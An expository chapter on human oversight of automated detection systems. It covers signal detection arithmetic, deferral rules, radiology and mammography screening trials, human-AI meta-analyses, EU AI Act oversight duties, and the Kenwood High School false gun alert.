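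Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three ways of describing the same detector's reliability to 60 students at the University of Michigan. In each ten-second trial, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while the detector warned of threats (people) in four drone images. They could see only the circle or the images at any one time, so checking the images interrupted the tracking. A threat appeared in 30% of trials. One group learned the detector's predictive values, meaning the share of alerts that were real and the share of trials without an alert that were safe. Another learned its overall share of correct answers, and the third learned its hit and correct rejection rates.

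| What students learned | Silent trials left unchecked, weaker detector | Silent trials left unchecked, better detector | Score out of 15, weaker detector | Score out of 15, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall share correct | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

When the weaker detector gave no alert, it was correct 92% of the time. Students who knew this mostly did not check the images, and they tracked the circle better than students who knew only the hit and correct rejection rates, who kept checking. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they found threats or in how often they obeyed an alert without checking. Every group received some figures, so the experiment cannot show whether giving people hit and correct rejection rates is worse than giving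 them no figures.

In the study by Du and colleagues, 8% of silent trials contained a threat. A student who cannot tell which ones should check all the silent trials or none, depending on the points at stake, because checking 8% of them at random gains nothing. Du and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat 92% as the ideal share to leave unchecked.

A *graded alarm* gives different signals for strong and weak evidence, such as "warning" and "caution". It addresses the problem that operators who have seen many false alerts distrust every alert equally. In the running example, only 1.9% of alerts are real. Suppose the machine issues a "warning" when the evidence is more than one standard deviation above its normal criterion, and a "caution" for the other alerts.

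| Signal | Alerts | Real cases | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 482 | 74 | 15% |
| Caution | 4,608 | 21 | 0.45% |

The machine is no more sensitive than before, but the operator now knows where to look hardest. However, operators may learn to ignore the cautions in the second row altogether, and these include more than a fifth of the flagged real cases. By the rule from the previous section, checking a caution is still only just worthwhile if the check is a fifth as bad as a false alarm.

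In the earlier experiments that Du and colleagues review, laboratory volunteers generally trusted and followed the stronger signals more. But in one of those experiments, people judging simulated sonar returns detected targets no better when rings on the display showed how likely each target was.

### Adding up two judgements

People combine their own evidence with a machine's inconsistently, so a designer may prefer to leave that step to a formula. If the two sets of errors are independent, the probability of any pair of answers is the product of their separate probabilities, both for real and for harmless cases. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by one likelihood ratio for the machine and one for the operator. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

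log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(machine's likelihood ratio) + ln(operator's likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, and that of a "no" is the miss rate divided by the correct rejection rate. The machine has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so its ratios are 19 and 1/19. The steady operator's rates are 90% and 10%, which give ratios of 9 and 1/9. With one real case in 1,000, the log-odds start at −6.91. An alert adds 2.94 and the operator's "yes" adds 2.20, which brings the log-odds to −1.77. This is a probability of 14.6%, the same result as the earlier count of cases.

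Yes-or-no answers throw away much of the evidence. Under the two equal bell curves, the logarithm of each likelihood ratio is the evidence, measured from the midpoint, multiplied by d'. If both sides report how strong their evidence is, the formula becomes a weighted sum with the two sensitivities as weights:

log-odds after = log-odds before + 3.29 × machine's evidence + 2.56 × operator's evidence

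Suppose the machine's evidence is −0.2, just too weak for an alert, while the operator is very suspicious, with evidence of +2.5. The log odds are −6.91 − 0.66 + 6.41 = −1.16, a probability of 24%. If we knew only that the machine gave no alert and the operator said "yes", the probability would be about 0.05%.

The sensitivity of the pair is the square root of 3.29² + 2.56², or 4.17. At the machine's hit rate of 95%, the pair would raise false alarms on 0.6% of harmless cases, compared with 5% for the machine alone. The operator would have to rate every case, including the 94,910 that the machine did not flag, so this method suits a clinic better than an airport.

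Weighting matters because the two sources are seldom equally good. In theory, adding a weaker source cannot make the result worse if its weight is correctly small, but it can if the two are weighted equally. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a contest to predict how new business ventures would do, combining the best human forecaster with the best language model did not improve on the model alone. Mixing strong forecasters with weaker ones generally lowered accuracy. By contrast, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) describes gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements as well documented.

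### How the sum goes wrong

Correlated errors reduce what the operator can add. If the two sets of noise have a correlation of ρ, the best weight for the operator's evidence is

(operator's d' − ρ × machine's d') / (1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.5, the weight on the operator's opinion drops from 2.56 to 1.22, and the pair's sensitivity drops from 4.17 to 3.46, barely above the machine's 3.29. At a correlation of 0.78, the weight is zero, so the operator's opinion, though quite accurate by itself, adds no information to the machine's output.

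A formula that ignores a correlation of 0.5 still ranks cases almost as well as possible, with a d' of 3.42. But it counts the shared evidence twice, so the true log-odds from the evidence are only about two thirds of what it calculates. Evidence that it puts at 100 to 1 should be about 22 to 1. An independent first judgement by the operator is important because an operator who has seen the machine's answer passes part of it back to the formula as if it were new evidence.

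A wrong estimate of the operator's criterion causes a different kind of error. Suppose the formula assumes a criterion of 0, but the operator's criterion has moved to +0.5 after complaints about needless searches. The operator now clears many doubtful cases, so a "clear" divides the odds of a threat by 4.4 instead of 9. If the machine's evidence puts the odds at 15 to 1 against a threat and the operator says "clear", the formula calculates 135 to 1. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, a bag should be opened whenever the odds against a threat are below 100 to 1. The formula therefore clears this bag, but the true odds are 66 to 1 and someone should have opened it.

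The designer can correct a steady shift by measuring the operator again, but that does not remove criterion noise.

### Which cases should go to a person

Operators have limited time, and a machine can often decide the easy cases better than they can. Under *deferral*, the machine decides some cases alone and passes the rest to an operator. This reduces fatigue and prevents operators from overruling the machine where it is more reliable.

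A good rule compares the expected loss from each option. Suppose that, given the machine's evidence, the probability of a real case is p. Suppose also that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and a check by the steady operator is as bad as 0.2 false alarms.

- If the machine clears the case, the expected cost is 100p.
- If the machine reports it, the expected cost is 1 − p.
- If the operator decides, the cost is 0.2 for the check, plus 10p for possible misses and 0.1 × (1 − p) for possible false alarms.

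To minimise expected loss, the machine should clear a case when p is below 0.33%, report it when p is above 6.4%, and pass it to the operator when p is between those limits. Applying this rule to the running example gives the following result.

| Arrangement | Cases the operator checks | Real cases missed | False alarms | Total cost, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator checks every alert | 5,090 | 14.5 | 500 | 2,970 |
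| Deferral | 2,070 | 12.6 | 373 | 2,050 |

Deferral cuts the operator's work by more than half. It also catches more real cases, because the operator no longer dismisses any of the strongest alerts. If a check by the operator were as bad as a false alarm, the operator would have nothing to do, since opening the bag would be no worse than looking at the image again.

The rule depends on the machine's probabilities being right, and on knowing how well the operator does on the cases in the middle. The operator may find the cases the machine is unsure about just as hard, so the machine's uncertainty alone is not enough reason to call a person. Agarwal and colleagues describe programs that learn from past records which kinds of case people judge better. They also warn that operators may change their behaviour once they know only certain cases reach them. For example, an operator who never sees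 an easy case might start to confirm too many.

### Ranking alerts for an overloaded team

When a team cannot investigate every alert, the order in which it works through them affects which intrusions it misses. The five analysts from the previous section had 800 hours for 5,090 alerts. If they spend half an hour on each of the 1,600 alerts with the strongest machine evidence, they will examine 87 of the 95 real intrusions, recognise 78 of them, and report 151 harmless alerts as real. They would recognise only 27 intrusions if they chose the 1,600 alerts at random. A quick look at every alert would find 73 but cause 1,180 false reports. Sorting the queue by the machine's score is better than either alternative, provided that the score is accurate.

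*Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning* (Kim, Dán and Zhu, 2024) proposes a program that, unlike a fixed ranking, takes account of what earlier investigations found and how often the analyst is wrong. The program works in 20-minute rounds.

1. The program estimates how likely it is that an attack has begun and which stage it has reached.
2. For each open alert, it calculates how far the analyst's verdict would be expected to separate "attack" from "no attack".
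3. The analyst investigates the alert whose verdict would help most and marks it as true or false.
4. The program updates its estimate, giving the verdict less weight if the analyst often errs. A verdict that is wrong half of the time changes nothing.
5. If the evidence for an attack passes a threshold, the program announces one. Otherwise, the next round begins.

They tested it in simulations of an attacker preparing to overload a network. The best of the simple alternatives always gave priority to the alerts with the lowest false alarm rates, which put the most useful alert in the simulated network last. That alert sounded in 96% of rounds during the first stage of an attack, but harmless activity also set it off in 53% of rounds.

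The new ranking cut the average time to detection by up to 79% when the analyst never erred. The gain fell to about 60% when the analyst was wrong 20% of the time, and to 16% when the analyst was wrong 40% of the time. When the attacker was hard to see and 40% of verdicts were wrong, one version of the program detected attacks later with randomly chosen investigations than with none, because analysts kept confirming false alerts. This delay disappeared when the program requested further checks of any alert that an analyst had called true.

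These results come from a model in which the attacker follows a plan the defender already knows. The model also gives the analyst a single error rate for true and false alerts, which hides any bias in the analyst's criterion. In the running example, an analyst who dismissed every alert would be right 98% of the time, so a program that estimated one overall error rate would treat these worthless verdicts as excellent.

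A system can also decide how long the operator spends on each case. Srivastava, Surana and Bullo (2012), in *Adaptive Attention Allocation in Human-Robot Systems*, model an operator whose accuracy rises with viewing time along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly. Skipping some cases can therefore be better than hurrying through all of them. Their support program chooses which cases to skip, how long to spend on the others and when the operator should rest, since both idle and overworked operators become slower. It also feeds the operator's decisions into a change detector, which then sends the cameras more often to places that look suspicious. They tested the design only on computed examples.

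### How radiologists use an AI's predictions

Deferral and fixed formulas would be unnecessary if operators combined the evidence well themselves. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists, who judged old chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The study used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer for each patient, so "accuracy" means agreement with that average.

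The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A perfect combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

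The average includes both gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a problem was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. To explain this, the team fitted a weighted sum like the one above to the radiologists' estimates. The radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

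Underweighting the AI's evidence could not have done harm by itself, because moving an estimate too little in the right direction still improves it. Neglecting the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's can move the estimate in the wrong direction. In an invented example, 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow puts this patient's risk at 10%. The AI's estimate is 30%, three times the average, so it looks like evidence for the condition, with a log-likelihood ratio of 1.35. With the fitted weights, the radiologist's new log-odds are 0.26 × 1.35 − 0.88 × 2.20, or −1.58, which is a risk of 17%. But if the AI's estimate was based on the same faint shadow, it added no information, and the radiologist's estimate should have stayed at 10%.

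This seems to conflict with the experiments on automation bias, in which doctors followed wrong advice too readily. But the same person can make both errors, giving too little weight to a confident, correct prediction and still letting a doubtful one worsen a good judgement.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out the best deferral rule for these radiologists. For one common finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even when a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in only about half the cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI's prediction. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the rule would have assigned far more cases to a radiologist with the AI's help. The best rule would lead to fewer serious errors than an unaided radiologist makes and would roughly halve the cost of the radiologists'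 time.

The experiment used an AI published in 2019, so its accuracy is out of date. The mistakes in combining evidence do not depend on that particular AI, but a better one would change which cases are worth a person's time. The radiologists also had little chance to learn, since they saw 50 example cases beforehand and did not use the AI daily over a long period.

### What happened in real screening programmes

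MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, gives the best evidence from working operators. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, with the program's marks on suspicious areas. This is a milder form of deferral, because the score determines only how many radiologists read a mammogram, and at least one always does.

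Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results after two years of follow-up.

| Result | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

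The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did not do much worse. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer surfaced later in that group (82 against 93), so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm, and two years is too short to tell. The trial tested the scores and the marks together, so the results don't show which of them helped.

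MASAI had no group without radiologists, but ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to testing AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that, compared with two radiologists, one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers and the AI alone found 2% fewer, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. Both met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. This suggests that a second person added little to the search once the AI was there. But the AI did not replace people altogether, because its alerts still went to the consensus meeting.

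Routine use has produced similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's national programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false alarms fell from 2.4% to 1.6%, and reading work fell by a third. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things may have changed at the same time.

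MASAI used an older version of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version used in the trial, so it would send more cancers to two readers. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the cancers that were found between screenings, so the upgrade did not help with the cancers that people miss.

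### What the average experiment found

Screening mammography may be an unusually favourable case, because it has skilled readers, large archives and years of development. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with an AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

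Whether the person or the AI was better at the task made the greatest difference to how well they did together. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination gained 0.46 over the person alone when the person was better, and lost 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that people can recognise a poor suggestion in a task they do well, but cannot tell when to defer to a machine that does it better. Decision tasks, which include detection, tended to show losses.

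Most of those experiments used simple classifiers and are now dated. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss was no longer detectable among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But it appears again in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

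The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. It is also a harsh standard, because every experiment measures the two solo scores with some error, and picking the higher one favours whichever score came out too high by luck. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the results of two largely separate sets of studies point in the same direction.

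Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. This fits Agarwal's conclusion that radiologists and AI should usually work separately. But Vaccaro's finding is a correlation across studies, and tasks that divide easily may differ from others in ways that also affect the results.

Some of the losses may come from how researchers run experiments. Berger and colleagues re-examined the studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 told participants whether their answers were right. When participants saw the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When they saw both, it did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. Explanations may persuade people without making them more accurate until they can compare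 the explanations with the outcomes. None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so this remains a promising guess. Baggage screeners and many others rarely learn whether they were right, so the result without correct answers is probably more relevant to them.

### When the machine's score is faulty

These comparisons assume that the machine works as intended. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a case in which it did not. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault gave the program wrong inputs for some families, and staff, who had not been told about it, saw scores that were too high or too low.

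The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence that did not depend on the faulty calculation.

This study is valuable beside the laboratory work on automation bias because it examines people doing their real job. Its findings are limited because the tool was an older statistical model, and because the study uses the recalculated score as the standard although it is unknown which children were actually in danger. It shows that these workers noticed something wrong in many cases, but not that they would have done better than a score that worked properly.

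### When a person adds accuracy

The hotline staff and the radiologists differed mainly in the information they had. The staff had evidence separate from the machine's, whereas most of the radiologists' information came from the X-ray that the AI had already analysed. Patients' clinical histories did help the radiologists. Before adding a person to an automated system, a designer should therefore ask what information that person will have that the machine lacks. A second look at the same image by someone less accurate than the machine is unlikely to help, however conscientious that person is.

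An operator's separate knowledge is of little use if they have no time to apply it or cannot act on it. Operators also need a realistic idea of their own ability. Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up work in which well-judged confidence in their own accuracy predicted which radiologists gained from the AI, while experience and unaided accuracy did not.

Removing the operator should improve accuracy when the operator has the final say, both operator and machine use the same evidence, and the machine is more accurate on the cases in question. In the chest X-ray experiment, this was true of the cases that the AI confidently called clear. Radiologists did better on them with the AI's help than without it, but the AI alone did better still. A system can decide such cases itself and send the doubtful ones to an operator, unless the law requires a human decision.

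The hotline fault exposes a weakness in that arrangement. A deferral rule uses the machine's score to decide whether a person should review a case, so a fault that makes dangerous cases score as safe also keeps them away from anyone who might notice. In the running example, the rule already clears about 97,700 cases without human review. If a broken sensor lowered the evidence in every case by one standard deviation, the rule would clear about 39 of the 100 real cases instead of 10, and the operator's queue would become shorter. Reviewing a random sample of the cases that the machine cleared with confidence could reveal such a fault, but with one real case in 1,000, the sample would have to be very large to catch the missed cases. It is more practical to watch for a change in the scores and to send known test cases through the machine.

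## Overseeing the operators: legal duties, testing and responsibility

Test cases with known answers can reveal a fault in an operator as well as in a machine, but the law seldom requires them. Most laws on automated decisions require a person to take part, and some require that person to be competent. They rarely require anyone to measure how many of the machine's mistakes the person catches.

### What the law asks of human review

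The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Many other countries have adopted similar rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required the human contribution to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

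Some rules apply to one kind of user or technology. Green describes a Canadian directive that requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses an automated system in a high-impact case. Washington State lets government agencies base high-impact decisions on facial recognition only if a person meaningfully reviews those decisions. Neither rule covers the reviewer's working conditions, unlike the European limit of 20 minutes at an X-ray screen.

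The EU's AI Act goes into more detail. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
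- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The Act names automation bias, but it only requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan still did much worse when some of the advice was wrong.

It would also be hard to prove that automation bias had affected a decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, points out that the proof would require knowing what the unbiased decision was, which is unclear when the dispute is about fairness. For example, the supplier of a hiring system might define fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, but the employer's overseer might not be bound by that definition. The analysis concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. A record of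 how the overseer handled cases with known answers would probably be better evidence.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of them to be the person using the system.

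Suppose each reviewer confirms 90% of true matches and 10% of false ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 81% of true matches and 1% of false ones. If the noise in their evidence has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both are looking at the same blurred photograph, the figures are 83% and 3.2%. The two-person check therefore prevents many wrongful stops but misses more of the people the system is looking for than a single reviewer would. The check is not required in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in these areas.

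None of these Article 14 duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

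### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that rules like these can make matters worse. He first argues that people cannot do what the rules expect of them, citing research in which people followed wrong advice, overrode good advice and still showed automation bias after training. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. US judges often overrule risk scores to detain defendants recommended for release, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

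Green also argues that an ineffective safeguard can legitimise a bad system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, provided that it did not determine the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it has to be accurate and fair, whoever makes the final decision.

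Blame then falls on the operator. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. The investigators had made a serious mistake, but the chief and the companies had chosen to introduce the system. The chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. A system with that error rate may still be worth keeping, since the alerts in the running example are worth checking even though 98% of them are false. But the error rate makes an arrest based on a match alone indefensible, and the department's leaders were in the best position to prevent such arrests.

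Green would require an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human check works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

Operators do sometimes catch errors. Green acknowledges the study of the Allegheny County hotline, where staff often disregarded miscalculated scores. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) cite other examples in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and argue that lawmakers need a clearer idea of what makes oversight effective. They say an effective overseer needs power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. By that standard, it is unfair to blame an operator who lacked the information or the power to prevent the harm.

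The EU's data protection supervisor takes a similar position. EDPS (2025) warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability, but still considers carefully structured oversight worthwhile. Both sides therefore want evidence that a particular check works. They disagree mainly about whether an agency should have to produce that evidence before adopting a system, and about how often it would be favourable.

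### Treating oversight as a detection task

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the overseer. The "real case" is a wrong or unfair output from the machine. Rejecting one is a hit, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm. The overseer's d' and criterion can therefore be measured, like any other operator's.

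This helps to explain how a capable overseer can do harm. Suppose a machine gets 50 of every 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and an overseer rejects 70% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones. Those rejection rates give a d' of 1.81 and a criterion of +0.38. The table compares this overseer with a more cautious one who has the same d'. The last column adds 10 points for each wrong decision the overseer accepts and 1 point for each correct decision the overseer rejects.

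| Overseer | Wrong decisions caught | Correct decisions overturned | Total errors left | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Criterion +0.38 | 35 | 95 | 110 | 245 |
| Criterion +1.63 | 12 | 5 | 44 | 389 |

If all errors are equally bad, the first overseer more than doubles the harm and the cautious one reduces it slightly. If a wrong decision that stands is ten times as bad, the first overseer halves the harm. Studies that find people override algorithms "in detrimental ways" often give both kinds of error equal weight, so they may underestimate the value of oversight where some errors are much worse than others.

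The cautious overseer in the table overrides only 1.7% of decisions. Green reports that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the machine too often. When the machine is usually right, such guidance could push overseers to reject more correct decisions. Checking which decisions overseers reject would be better than counting how many.

Overseers also need to be able to see the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed displays, too little viewing time and lack of training among the reasons people miss warning signs. Unfairness is especially hard to notice because it often lies in a pattern across many cases. An overseer who reviews rejected job applicants one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of the rejections.

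*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants picked candidates of different races about equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases when the bias was strongest. The candidates were similarly qualified, so participants had little reason to reject any particular recommendation. An employer might therefore find the bias more easily by comparing selection rates between racial groups than by reviewing recommendations one at a time.

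Better information may help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. Green cites earlier studies in which explanations increased trust in wrong recommendations, but an explanation of one prediction might affect people differently from information about how a system treats different groups.

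Measuring an overseer's sensitivity to unfairness (d') also requires agreement on the correct answer. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) gave a fairness tool to 35 human resources professionals and 35 job seekers. Each participant chose the personal attribute they considered most important, then named the group that suffered the most bias on that attribute. Two careful people could therefore give different answers, so testers would first have to agree on which attributes and measures of fairness count.

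### How many test cases an operator needs

A *seeded test case* is a case with a known answer, placed in an operator's normal work to measure performance. Airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener responds, or fails to, the software records the result and reveals that the threat was artificial. This gives screeners feedback on misses, which ordinary work almost never provides. The researchers who slipped known cancers into a hospital's mammography work used the same idea.

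The main practical problem is the number of cases required. Suppose an airport wants to tell screeners with a 90% hit rate from those with an 80% hit rate. It picks a number of misses that would be unusual for the better screeners and retrains anyone who reaches it. If the seeded cases are independent and equally difficult, the binomial distribution gives these results:

| Seeded cases | Misses that lead to retraining | 90% screeners wrongly retrained | 80% screeners identified |
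|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 37% |
| 50 | 9 or more | 6% | 69% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% |
| 200 | 28 or more | 4% | 99% |

About 100 cases are enough for a reasonable test of one screener against a fixed standard. A shorter test will miss many of the weaker screeners. Comparing two screeners takes more cases because both scores are uncertain. With about 200 cases each, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

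Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. The queue in the running example has 95 real cases among 5,090 alerts, so adding 100 seeded threats would roughly double the share of threats that the operator sees. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the measured hit rate may be higher than the operator would achieve without seeding. If the seeding is permanent, however, this effect is an advantage, because it keeps operators used to finding threats.

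### Audits and second readers

Seeded cases test only for threats that somebody has thought of. An audit of dismissed alerts can also find unfamiliar threats, but a purely random audit is inefficient. The steady operator dismisses about 4,500 alerts, of which nine or ten are real. An auditor would have to re-examine about 1,200 of them, chosen at random, for a 95% chance that the sample included at least one missed threat.

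The machine's score can greatly shorten the search. In the graded alarm described earlier, 482 of the 5,090 alerts were strong enough to count as a "warning". The steady operator would dismiss about 375 of these, including about seven real ones. An auditor who examined just those 375 could find most of the operator's misses, if the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. The auditor should also check a small random sample of the weaker alerts, because the score cannot help find real cases that the machine scored low and the operator dismissed.

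Independent second readers also find many targets that the first reader missed, as double reading of mammograms shows. But readers who know that someone else will look may search less carefully, so a manager should occasionally measure each reader separately.

### Gaming, privacy and incentives

Operators may learn to recognise the tests. If an airport has a small library of artificial threats, or the inserted images have unnaturally sharp edges, screeners can score well without getting better at finding real bombs. Managers can also inflate scores by choosing easy test cases. Having an outside body choose the cases and replace them regularly would reduce both problems.

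A test that contains only threats has a more basic flaw, because an operator can get a perfect score by reporting everything. It punishes only misses. The reverse happens when supervisors count complaints about needless searches but have no way to count misses. In the running example, with a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, the two kinds of pressure lead to these extremes:

| What the employer punishes | Safest behaviour for the operator | Real alerts missed | False alerts confirmed | Cost |
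|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only misses | Confirm everything | 0 | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Only false alarms | Dismiss everything | 95 | 0 | 9,500 |
| Both, in proportion to the harm | Use a criterion of −0.25 | 6 | 756 | 1,350 |

Few operators would go to either extreme, but pressure of this kind could move their criterion in the same direction. An employer who uses seeded cases should therefore also score how the operator handles ordinary harmless alerts. Using the scores for coaching may encourage operators to admit doubts and report near misses, which they have a reason to hide if the scores are used for dismissals.

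Testing also raises privacy questions. A log of every decision, pause and eye movement could help separate lapses from low sensitivity, but it would also let employers monitor operators constantly. Group averages are enough to evaluate a new display, and individual scores are needed only for coaching or certification. Audits can also intrude on other people's privacy, because re-examining dismissed alerts may mean reading private messages or medical records again.

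### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police with drawn guns handcuffed a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating Doritos while waiting for a lift home. Software from Omnilert had flagged an object in his hand as a possible gun.

The machine's alert went through two human checks. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's staff review alerts that pass a set threshold, and that they forwarded this one. A lawsuit alleges that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. The school system's safety officials then had to validate or cancel the alert according to what they saw in the images. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

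- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05–7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a safety coordinator who works with the police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives.

The officials responsible for judging the image therefore got it right within two minutes. The principal, who had received the alert only "for awareness", made the mistake. Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received the alert, according to the local news outlet The Banner. The principal had opened a link in a text message and enlarged the video on a phone, which can hide a cancellation message.

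Each extra recipient was in effect another operator who could start a police response. If each of 15 people independently had a 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, there would be a 14% chance that at least one of them did. This invented example supports the inspector general's recommendation to reconsider how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended using Omnilert's app instead of text messages and training staff and police twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the school system retrained administrators in November 2025 and said it would adopt the recommendations.

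The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service had filtered out 96% of the objects flagged by the software. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags led to a necessary police call. Calculating the software's false alarm rate would also require the number of harmless objects it examined. Matthews notes that some of the alerts that did not require a police call involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

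The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which detects objects and does not use race. The student's grandfather is sceptical, and also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. That question is about the operator and is separate from whether the software is biased. A program that does not use race could still raise more false alarms for one group, so a full assessment would compare false alarm rates between groups for both the software and the staff.

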